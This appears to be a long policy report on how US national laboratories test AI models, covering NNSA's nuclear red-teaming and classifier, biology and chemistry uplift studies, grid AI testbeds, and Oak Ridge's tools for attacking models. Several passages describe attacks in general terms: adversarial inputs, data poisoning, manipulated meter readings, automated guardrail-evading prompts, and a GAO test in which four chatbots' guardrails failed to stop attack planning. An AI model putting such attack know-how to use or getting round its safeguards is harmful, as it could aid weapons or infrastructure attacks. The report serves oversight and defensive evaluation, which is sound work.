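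The Forum releases material from this work only after experts have reviewed it, partly to avoid publishing something useful to an attacker. It also wants to avoid what it calls an attention hazard, in which publicity leads someone to an idea they would not otherwise have pursued. Both concerns are reasonable, but they make it hard to tell how much the companies have done. It is unclear whether any other developer has adopted the classifier or built its own with NNSA's help. The Forum's 2026 publication on nuclear security still described uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build, which suggests that Anthropic's blueprint had not become the industry standard.

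### What Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers

A system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model, is a natural place to report nuclear testing. Anthropic published one on 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. It has sections on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the model's autonomy, but none on nuclear or radiological weapons.

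The card does not explain the omission. NNSA may have stopped testing Claude, it may have tested the new model and kept the results secret, or Anthropic may have decided that nuclear risk did not need its own section.

Companies can publish more about their tests for other weapons. Anthropic had experts rate from 0 to 4 how much the model helped them plan chemical and biological attacks. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. Because these ratings are public, readers can see that the specialists disagreed and give the result less weight. The public cannot tell whether NNSA's experts have disagreed about Claude in the same way.

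### The break with the Trump administration

On 27 February 2026 the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, Associated Press). The order followed a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement.

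Trump gave agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The outcome of that review does not appear to be public. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still carrying out the order in September and was about to move the last of its classified AI work to other companies' models. The Pentagon's progress is weak evidence about NNSA, which is part of DOE, not the Pentagon.

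The order may cover safety testing, because DOE's review included contracts as well as uses, and red teaming on a classified computer requires some agreement with the company. The argument against this reading is that NNSA was examining Claude for dangers and did not depend on it as a tool. If the order did end the tests, it did so for reasons unconnected with nuclear risk, and the government would know less about what Claude could do while the public could still use it.

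### Does AI add to nuclear risk?

Some critics doubt that there was much to test for. Gault (2025) asked in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* whether the classifier would work. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks Anthropic's promise is a magic trick and security theatre. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

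The first difficulty is that public facts can add up to something the government treats as secret. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. A model trained on a large part of the internet, but on no classified documents, might help many more people do the same.

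Models can also work out things they have not read, though how well is debatable. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic says its newest model is better at novel reasoning in mathematics and science. But red-teamers who tested it on biology and chemistry found that it rarely came up with new ideas and that some of its figures were guesses. This partly supports Khlaaf's argument, because confident but wrong numbers would be little help to a bomb designer. The argument will be weaker for later models if their reasoning continues to improve.

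The Phillips case also supports the sceptics. If an undergraduate could produce a design fifty years ago, a lack of designs is probably not what stops people from building nuclear weapons. The usual explanation is that they cannot get fissile material. Producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, governments guard the existing stocks, and a chatbot cannot supply any. On this view, a terrorist group with perfect instructions and no material is no closer to a bomb, and the money spent on classifiers would be better spent on guards and inspections.

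This argument is strong for terrorists but weaker for governments. A state with a nuclear programme may be short of experienced engineers, and advice that saved it a few failed attempts could shorten the programme. A paper design is also far from a working device, so there may be a lot of practical knowledge that a model could supply. A dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, does not need fissile material. It would do far less damage than a nuclear explosion, but its materials are much easier to find.

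The disagreement is largely about how much good advice helps someone who lacks the other things needed to build a nuclear weapon. An uplift study could narrow the disagreement, but none on nuclear weapons appears to be public, and staff with security clearances would have to run the study and grade the participants' plans. NNSA's red teamers must already have some idea of how much relevant information Claude can provide. That knowledge would help to rebut Khlaaf's argument or prove it right, but it is secret.

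### Secrecy, voluntary testing and publicity

The complaint about secrecy is that NNSA has not published even a general result, so the public cannot tell whether Claude did well or whether later models did worse. Nobody expects NNSA to publish the questions or the answers. A possible reply is that any result would help an attacker choose a model. That is a good reason for waiting until the developer has fixed the problem, but a poor one for never publishing a result.

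Other parts of the government have been more open. In November, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) described a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its investigators developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, whose guardrails failed to stop them. The finding concerns terrorism in general, so it is not direct evidence on nuclear weapons. But it shows that a federal body can name four companies' products and report publicly that their safeguards failed.

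Another objection is that Anthropic took part by choice. A company with weaker safeguards can decline, and its models are the ones that most need the test. The classifier also covers only conversations that pass through Anthropic's own systems, not models that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Some members of Congress want to replace this voluntary approach, and the ATOMIC Act is one of the bills on the subject. A law can make a company hand over a model, but developing the classifier took more than a year of willing cooperation. The voluntary arrangement was also fragile on the government's side, as the events of February 2026 showed.

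Finally, a safety partnership is good advertising for a company that sells to the government. When Anthropic disclosed the red teaming in November 2024, it had just launched a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. The classifier followed in August 2025, a month after the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a deal worth up to $200 million. By early 2026, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, one of the three weapons laboratories, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Anthropic was also a partner in the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme of AI for science. So DOE was testing a product its own laboratories used, and neither DOE nor Anthropic had much to gain from announcing a failure.

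The work was still a real test. Anthropic published the classifier's miss rate and described its false alarms, though it could have left both out. Livermore also had good reason to want an honest test, because its own scientists were using the model. But NNSA helped design the classifier, chose the indicators and checked the labels, so its approval is not independent. A laboratory that had no part in the project could write several thousand new prompts, most of them harmless, test the classifier on them, and publish only the detection and false alarm rates. Publishing those rates would disclose nothing about weapons, and they would be much better evidence than the 96% figure.

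## Testing for chemical and biological risk

DOE coordinates some of the government's work on whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but it does not lead that work, as it does for nuclear weapons. The best-documented test by one of its laboratories is a Los Alamos study that used a model supplied by OpenAI. Novices with ChatGPT did somewhat better at a harmless biology task than novices with only the internet, but with only ten participants, the difference could easily be due to chance. The company Scale AI, not DOE, built the main recent chemistry test, DualChem, with CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, and published the results in October 2026.

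### Why DOE does not lead

Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of Restricted Data, and drug companies, the military and several civilian agencies employ specialists in both fields. An agency that wants a test can therefore hire people to write and grade it without involving DOE.

In 2025 CAISSI, then called CAISI, made agreements worth up to $3 million in total with several suppliers to develop chemical and biological tests for AI models (*Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, GovernmentContracts.us, 2025). The agreements ran for a year from August 2025, with options to extend them for four more years. One of the suppliers, Signature Science (2025), is a Texas contractor that specialises in biological and chemical threats.

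Some of the work still involves secrets, such as intelligence about what particular groups are trying to make, and DOE has secure buildings and computers for handling them. But the 2024 memorandum gave the Department of Homeland Security the job of supplying threat information.

The laboratories have places where people can try out a model's instructions, which matters more in biology than in nuclear physics. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out that biological threats have no bottleneck like fissile material, because the equipment is common and the starting materials occur in nature. One of the main barriers for novices is a lack of practical skill, so it matters whether a model can provide that skill.

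### The plan at Los Alamos

On 10 July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how much GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's latest model, could help people in a biology laboratory. OpenAI (2024) planned to compare how well both experts and novices did standard tasks, such as growing cells, separating them in a centrifuge and putting foreign genetic material into an organism. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more complex work that someone could misuse. GPT-4o could handle images and speech as well as text, so participants could point a camera at the bench and ask what to do next.

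Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) presented the study as support for Executive Order 14110 and set up a group to assess the risks of AI.

Earlier tests had relied on written tasks, in which, according to Los Alamos, GPT-4 gave people "a mild uplift" in finding information that could lead to a biological threat. But someone who can write a good plan may be unable to carry it out. OpenAI gave the example of mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Writing that a sample needs this analysis is much easier than doing the analysis correctly.

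Much of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up through practice. A novice has to notice that an experiment has gone wrong, work out why, and try again, often with equipment that does not match the instructions. A model may be able to give the right remedy for every common fault and still be little help if its user cannot describe the problem. A written exam cannot reveal this weakness, because its questions already describe the problem properly.

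### What the study found

Romero-Severson and colleagues published the results in December 2025, 17 months after the announcement. The study was smaller and simpler than planned. All ten participants were Los Alamos employees with no experience of this kind of laboratory work, so the results do not cover experts. Five could use the internet and type questions to ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model. The other five had only the internet. Over about three days, each participant tried to modify *E. coli* bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Those who failed could try once more.

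| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The apparently large gap on the first attempt is a difference of two people, and the gap in each of the other rows is a difference of one. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in four.

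Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift but say that the study was too small for statistical significance. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), presented the findings as showing ways AI can improve novices' skills, for good or harmful purposes. The later paper's more cautious wording fits the data better.

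The design also made uplift hard to detect. Specialists helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, so the success rates do not measure what a novice could do alone. The task was too easy. Three of the five people who used the internet without ChatGPT finished it, which left little room for ChatGPT to raise the success rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

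The researchers' observations in the laboratory may be more useful than the scores. They first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, as planned, but the volunteers found it distracting and mostly used text instead. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, though its long answers slowed people down.

Given these difficulties, one possible safeguard is for models to refuse to give specific instructions on operating common biology equipment. This might slow down a malicious novice, but it would also seriously hinder legitimate users, because students and technicians ask the same questions every day.

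Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget, while OpenAI provided the models and technical help. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) still cited the collaboration but gave no new results. It is unclear whether the partners ever tested experts. Testing them would be worthwhile because a trained biologist already has much of the practical skill that novices lack and might make better use of a model's advice.

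It is also unclear how much other chemical and biological testing DOE's laboratories did in 2025 and 2026. DOE may run its own classified tests under its agreement with Commerce, and the public would not normally hear about them.

### A larger trial outside DOE

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks related to virology. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or nearly 24,000 hours in total if everyone attended every session. Unlike the volunteers at Los Alamos, they had no human guidance apart from training in safety and in using AI models.

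The models made no significant difference. Of the participants who had them, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, or roughly four people against five in groups of about equal size. The work was so hard that almost everyone failed, which is the opposite of the problem at Los Alamos. A model could have helped many people get further without helping them finish.

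One explanation is that text cannot replace practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They used transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including recommending the wrong materials and method. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but it does not show that current models are unhelpful in a laboratory.

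Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments overestimate how much the need for tacit knowledge hinders people trying to build biological weapons. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that models can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. One determined person's success is weak evidence about novices in general, and making an explosive is different from producing a virus. Still, a government worried about rare attacks has to consider the most capable amateurs as well as average ones.

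Models have done much better on computer-based work. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviews these results, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A model's high score on a written test is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with it in a laboratory.

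### DualChem

DualChem is a written test with 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and evaluations, developed the test under a research agreement signed with CAISI in February 2025. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

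All the questions are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve legitimate research or a harmful purpose. They resemble what a chemistry student might ask, without the cover stories and obvious bad intent common in other safety tests. This makes them realistic but often leaves no clearly right decision about whether to answer.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the more than 30 models Scale tested averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best scored about 67%. Scale also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. That is a sizeable improvement for people who already know some chemistry, although it only brought them to about the level of the average model. Sehwag does not mention whether the graduates without a model could use the internet. If they could not, a search engine might have provided part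 of the same improvement.

The models often identified a question as dual-use and then answered it anyway. This is not necessarily a failure, since a model that refused every such question would be nearly useless to chemists. More worryingly, the models' refusals did not seem to depend on how the risks compared with the benefits. Sehwag told FedScoop that researchers would expect more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Training a model to identify danger would not be enough to fix this, because the models often did so already.

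Sehwag credits CAISSI and unnamed government experts with advice on the scope of the test and the categories of question. Some of these experts could have come from a DOE laboratory, but Scale has not named any laboratory. Scale has a commercial interest in the project, since it hopes DualChem will be a blueprint for tests in other fields and has offered to build them.

### What each design is good for

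The Los Alamos study and DualChem both measure whether models help people with work that someone could misuse, but they make very different compromises.

| | Los Alamos study | DualChem |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real bacteria and equipment, with specialists available to help | Realistic questions, but no laboratory work |
| Cost | High for every repeat, because each participant needs space, materials and supervision | Mostly the cost of writing and checking the questions, with cheap repeats |
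| Speed | Weeks to months for each study | Probably hours or days for a new model |
| Secrecy | Open method and results | Open summary, but secret questions |

Neither project needed much secrecy for national security reasons. Los Alamos could publish its method because the task was harmless. Scale keeps its questions secret to stop them leaking into training data. But a physical test of a dangerous task would put participants at risk and could look like weapons development.

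Suppose a company plans to release a model in two weeks and an official must advise whether it needs stronger safeguards. A set of questions like DualChem could show whether the model knows more chemistry than the previous one and whether it refuses more risky requests. A physical study would finish long after the release. Los Alamos published its results on o1 after OpenAI had released newer models.

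The official would also want to know how much risk a model adds to the tools an attacker already has, which CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* treats as the main question. A score of 67% does not measure this. A physical study with an internet-only group comes closer, and its results could inform slower decisions, such as how much weight to give question scores or whether to spend more on controlling access to materials. But it would need far more than ten participants, and a task harder than the one at Los Alamos and easier than those in the larger trial.

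Question sets also become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in the harder tasks, which in theory matter most for real-world risk. Models can still score higher on DualChem, but it will probably need harder questions.

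Romero-Severson and colleagues propose combining the two designs. A group of institutions would run one or more large physical studies, find the exact points at which models help or mislead people, and turn those points into tests that can be run on every new model. This would suit the government's division of labour, since DOE has the wet laboratories and CAISI has the agreements with developers. Rodriguez and colleagues took a step in this direction by using records from a physical trial to examine the advice that models give. They found that the advice has improved since 2025, but only another physical trial could show whether novices would now succeed more often.

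## Testing AI for use in the power grid and inside the laboratories

Besides testing whether criminals could misuse a model, the laboratories test whether it is reliable and secure enough to use. A grid operator who relies on a model to forecast demand needs to know how often its forecasts are wrong and whether an intruder could make them wrong. Lawrence Livermore opened a testbed for such models, Mjölnir, in April 2026, and Oak Ridge has had a research centre for AI security since 2023. Neither appears to have published scores for any model. The laboratories have also become large users of commercial AI. About 1,500 of their scientists spent a day trying new models in February 2025, and by August OpenAI's models were running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos and Claude was available across Livermore.

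### How Mjölnir works

Livermore and DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) developed Mjölnir, a testbed for AI that helps run the grid, plan it or manage energy supplies. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the testbed's intended users are utilities, grid operators, companies that sell energy technology or AI, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". It is unclear who decides which organisations qualify.

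A user uploads a model and runs simulated attacks that try to manipulate its behaviour or extract private information from it. DOE has not published a list of the attacks, but both types are well known. Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's electricity demand from meter readings and weather data. An attacker who can alter some of the readings, by amounts too small to notice, might lower the forecast so that the operator schedules too few power stations. Another attacker might send the model thousands of queries to try to work out when a particular factory in the training data shuts down for the night.

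Mjölnir then estimates how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something around it has failed or an intruder has taken control of it. Users can compare models on these measures to see which is most robust and by how much.

The comparison matters because the best model in normal conditions may not be the best one under attack. For example, one forecasting model might have an average error of 2% on clean data and 9% under attack, while another has 3% and 4%. The first would do better on an ordinary accuracy test, but a utility worried about sabotage would probably choose the second, knowing that its forecasts would be slightly less accurate in normal conditions.

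DOE has not published any results, and FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* does not report any. Vendors may be more willing to upload their models if the scores stay private, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the AI on sale to utilities is generally robust or fragile. DOE did not announce a pass mark or require anyone to use the testbed, so a vendor with a weak product can skip the testing unless its customers start asking for scores before they buy.

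Besides Mjölnir, DOE has dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories, mostly for trying out new hardware and software, and its teams also use them for red teaming, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) works on a single project in more depth. Its partners, which include Siemens and Lawrence Berkeley, are developing AI to detect attacks on groups of small energy sources such as solar panels and batteries. NLR attacks that AI in a simulated network to find its weaknesses. This is a sensible precaution, because an intruder who can fool the AI could go undetected.

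### Stormbreaker and AI agents

In July 2026, CESER and Livermore announced Stormbreaker, the successor to Mjölnir. It tests large language models and agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks). It covers power systems and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers and pumps.

An agent is harder to test than a forecasting model because its performance depends on its instructions, the user's wording, the available tools and the network it works on, as well as the underlying model. The usual benchmark varies only the model, giving each one the same fixed set of problems. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), such a benchmark can fail to predict how a system will perform in a real and changing setting.

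Stormbreaker offers two alternatives. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one or more components and measures the effect. For instance, an agent might find a faulty relay when it has a network-scanning tool, then fail at the same task without it. The operator could then conclude that the success depended on the tool as well as the model. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The faulty relay might be one of ten devices at first, then one of a hundred, then one of a thousand with misleading labels.

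A test that keeps getting harder stays useful as models improve, unlike the biology benchmarks that models have outgrown, but its results are harder to summarise. A utility may learn that an agent can handle 300 devices under one set of instructions and 80 under another, and would still have to judge which case is closer to its own network.

DOE says operators can also use Stormbreaker to test how well AI supports defensive tasks or how an adversary could use AI to attack. The skills measured by these reliability and misuse tests overlap heavily, since an agent that can find a weakness in a substation's network can report it or exploit it. As with Mjölnir, DOE announced the testbed without any results.

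### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge opened its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023, a month before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It is separate from NIST's similarly named testing centre. Ballard (2023) reported in *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research* that CAISER would study threats ranging from individual privacy to international security.

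Its founders set it up to research the weaknesses and risks of AI, develop ways of testing AI products, write reports with industry and national security partners, and inform policymakers and the public. Its first partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the science arm of the Department of Homeland Security. Its early work covered AI for cybersecurity, biometrics (such as face recognition), the analysis of maps and satellite images, and nuclear non-proliferation.

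In most of these uses, the AI interprets data that an opponent can tamper with. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* gives the example of an automated car that no longer recognises a stop sign because someone has stuck a few pieces of black tape on it. An opponent can also "poison" a model by adding false examples to its training data. For non-proliferation, the worry would be that a monitoring system overlooks a hidden nuclear site because the site's owner has learned how to fool it.

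The centre's best-known products are two tools for attacking models. Lantern lets a researcher try out attacks interactively and see their effects. One type of attack makes changes to an image that people can hardly see but that completely change what a model reports. Researchers had shown this weakness by 2013, according to *Lantern*, an article about the tool. Photon, which Oak Ridge introduced in March 2026, automates the search for weaknesses and runs many attacks at once on the Frontier supercomputer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* reports that Photon can send a model 60,000 prompts an hour, each designed to get past the model's restrictions.

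That figure measures speed, and Oak Ridge did not say how many of the prompts succeeded or which models it had tested, so it is hard to judge how much better Photon is than a skilled human team. Much of an automated campaign may consist of slight variations on the same few tricks. Still, a developer who has fixed a fault can repeat the whole campaign the next day, which would be impractical with human testers.

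CAISER is still active, and its work has broadened. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes assessments that cover hardware, data suppliers and human procedures as well as the model. The centre tests AI-powered cyber defences on a simulated network and works on drones, vehicles and robots. It is no longer only a tester, because it also develops its own AI, including very small models that run on cheap chips and systems for analysing satellite images and battlefields. Building such systems probably makes its staff better at finding faults in other people's.

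### The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam

On 28 February 2025, nine national laboratories held the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session, a one-day event where their scientists tried out new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The hosts were Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Idaho, Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Princeton Plasma Physics. Nearly 50 people from Sandia joined the group at Los Alamos. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* puts total attendance at about 1,500, while Plata and Yazak's *It's Time to Jam* puts it at more than 1,600.

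Each scientist used the models, which included OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to try to solve a difficult problem from their own field. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host ‘jam session’ to test AI models* explains that participants recorded their prompts, the model's replies, the results and their own analysis. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's agenda set aside five and a half hours for this work and one hour for writing it up. It called the event a "Model Assessment", although OpenAI gave the instructions and both companies had offered training sessions beforehand.

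OpenAI later reported that scientists had asked more than 4,000 research questions and used more than 20,000 prompts, but it did not publish any scores.

The laboratories' own articles are more informative because they describe particular attempts. At Los Alamos, the mathematician Russell Bent asked an AI model about ways to represent natural gas pipelines mathematically. It correctly identified many of the approaches in the literature and wrote code that would fit into the existing software, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025). Paul Baity at Brookhaven had more trouble using a model to add a new kind of particle to a physics simulation. The model got the particle's spin wrong and could not tell which files needed changing. Baity had working code by the end of the day, but thought that for moderately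 complex tasks, coaxing the model probably takes as long as doing the work oneself.

Other participants also found the models good at summarising and at writing short, well-defined pieces of code, but worse at problems that nobody had solved before. Chuntian Cao, also at Brookhaven, found that a model could reproduce known values for how atoms scatter X-rays but could not solve a new problem about water that depended on them. Some sceptics changed their minds. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) reports that the quality of the output stunned Bob Runkle, a manager there whom earlier AI had not impressed.

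OpenAI promised a report on the findings in *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session*, and Plata and Yazak wrote that the nine laboratories would review and combine their results, then send feedback to the developers. No combined report appears to be public. A smaller workshop on nuclear energy research did publish its methods and a case study from each of its 14 teams, in *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025).

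### Whether the Jam was an evaluation

The Jam was an evaluation only in a loose sense. Its organisers collected records of how models handled real problems, from people who could recognise a wrong answer. Few companies could assemble 1,500 such people. But the scientists chose their own problems and judged the answers in their own ways. If a chemist liked Claude and a physicist disliked o3-mini, the difference might have come from the model, the problem or the person. For the same reason, repeating the event with a newer model would not show how much the models had improved.

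The quality of the tests also varied. Bent and Baity ran small but proper tests. Bent could compare the model's code with programs he had already written, and Baity had deliberately chosen a problem that was hard but possible to check. Cao's problem had no known solution, so a failure showed little about the model except that it was not exceptionally good.

The organisers claimed little more than this. Argonne National Laboratory described the results as a "first-pass proxy" for the tools' likely effect on science, and planned the event as the first of a series with several companies. Oak Ridge hoped the event would help lay the groundwork for a set of standard problems. Such a set would be the most useful result, because a few hundred of the 4,000 questions, with agreed answers and a marking scheme, would make a good benchmark for scientific work.

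The Jam was also a promotional event. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, addressed the participants at Oak Ridge, and Wright compared AI development to the Manhattan Project. A scientist who had free access to the best models for the day, and a company employee on hand to help, would probably leave with a better opinion of them than one who worked alone. The Jam offered only limited evidence for deciding whether to rely on a model.

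### Company models on laboratory computers

Los Alamos had agreed to install OpenAI's models before the Jam. It announced the partnership on 30 January 2025, three months after publishing a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The models were to run on the supercomputer Venado, which Los Alamos would move to a classified network and share with Livermore and Sandia. The Albuquerque Journal reported that up to 15,000 scientists would have access.

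Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that o3 was running on Venado's classified network. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, but it is unclear whether any of them has replaced o3 on Venado, or how many of the 15,000 scientists use the system. Updating a model on a classified network takes longer than updating one on a website, so scientists there may be working with much older AI than they could use at home.

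Livermore made a similar commitment to Anthropic in July 2025, when it extended Claude to the whole laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 employees. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* presented the arrangement as one that other DOE laboratories could learn from and adapt. By early 2026 Claude was also in use or on trial at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios, and Idaho National Laboratory was trying it for coding, according to FedScoop.

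President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology put all of this in doubt. FedScoop reported a six-month phase-out for agencies already using the technology, while O'Brien and Toropin reported that only the Pentagon had six months and most agencies had to stop immediately. By either account, DOE had to stop by late August. It is unclear whether Livermore still has Claude.

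On the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive that barred the military's contractors and suppliers from doing business with Anthropic, according to the law firm Taft's bulletin *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). Contractors run all but one of the national laboratories, and some of these contractors also work for the military. It is unclear whether the directive ever affected the laboratories.

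Livermore could not have foreseen this from any of the testing described above. A model can be accurate, robust and well protected, and still become unavailable because of a dispute between its maker and the government. A laboratory can reduce the risk by keeping a second company's model available and checking that important work runs on both.

### Why the laboratories want company models

The laboratories' main argument is that their work is getting harder and the best tools now come from private companies. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's statement announcing the OpenAI partnership, its director, Thom Mason, said that threats to the country were becoming more complex and required new approaches. He expected OpenAI's models to make the laboratory more successful at both national security and science. Jason Pruet, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said after the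 Jam that the technology could "change the slope of progress in the country".

Court Corley, the chief AI scientist at Pacific Northwest, wants partnerships that combine AI companies' models with the laboratories' expertise in science and energy. Scientists who use the models every day can find gaps in them, and the companies can then fix those gaps. Kevin Dixon of Sandia said that AI is changing so quickly that no single team or laboratory has all the answers.

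The evidence that the models save time is weaker. Nancy Washton, a chemist at Pacific Northwest, said that working with AI allowed a scientist to do five times as much. This is one enthusiastic person's estimate, and Baity's experience on the same day was quite different. Both were describing models from early 2025, and newer ones are considerably better at code and mathematics. A laboratory could find out whether models save its staff time by timing them on similar tasks with and without a model, much as the Los Alamos biology study compared two groups of novices.

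Even without such a study, the argument for some access is strong. The laboratories cannot judge tools they are not allowed to use, and a weapons laboratory with much worse AI than its foreign counterparts would be a problem in itself. DOE also depends on AI for the grid. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that DOE officials said in November 2026 that AI was helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another.

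### The security argument from CSIS

Jacob Wentz, a research intern at a Washington think tank, weighs these benefits against the security risks in CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. He supports the partnerships and expects them to help defence research. AI developers are running short of good training data, while the laboratories have decades of scientific records and can produce new data with simulations that few others could run. A model can help design a simulated experiment, a supercomputer can run it, and the results can help train the next model. In weapons work, this could reveal faults in ageing warheads before they become serious.

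Wentz also argues that the partnerships make theft riskier for the thief. If a foreign government breaks into an AI company's computer to steal an unreleased model, the United States may treat the break-in as commercial espionage and do little. If the computer is close to nuclear weapons work, American officials may suspect that the intruder was studying nuclear systems and retaliate much more severely. A government that foresees this may decide that the model is not worth the risk.

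But the same suspicion could turn a theft into a crisis. The United States might respond to an intruder who wanted only the model as if the intruder had attacked the nuclear deterrent. It cannot remove this danger and still deter thieves, because the possibility of an excessive response is what deters them.

The deterrent effect is probably also the weaker of the two. It works only if the thief knows that the computer is near nuclear work, and that thief can look for the same model elsewhere, such as at OpenAI, which has its own copies of any model it installs at Los Alamos. Wentz accepts that better-protected laboratories would lead attackers to look for softer targets, such as a partner company or a shared cloud service. Chinese state-linked hackers have already used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data, and each new partner gives them another possible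 target.

How serious this risk is depends on the arrangement. Venado is on a classified network that outsiders cannot reach over the internet, although Wentz warns that isolated networks can still be attacked. The greater risk is in the unclassified systems around the weapons work, where staff prepare data, train models and share files with partners. Wentz's argument is reasonable as a warning about what could happen, but the past attacks it cites involve AI companies and cloud accounts, and none was a theft through a national laboratory.

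Wentz recommends that Congress renew a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and that the government designate frontier AI as critical infrastructure, which would give developers more help against foreign hackers. Wentz also wants strict identity checks for users of the American Science Cloud, a planned system for sharing the laboratories' data with universities and companies, and wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories. Keeping that data inside would be the most direct protection, but it would also deny AI companies some data they cannot get anywhere else.

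## The FASST proposal of 2024

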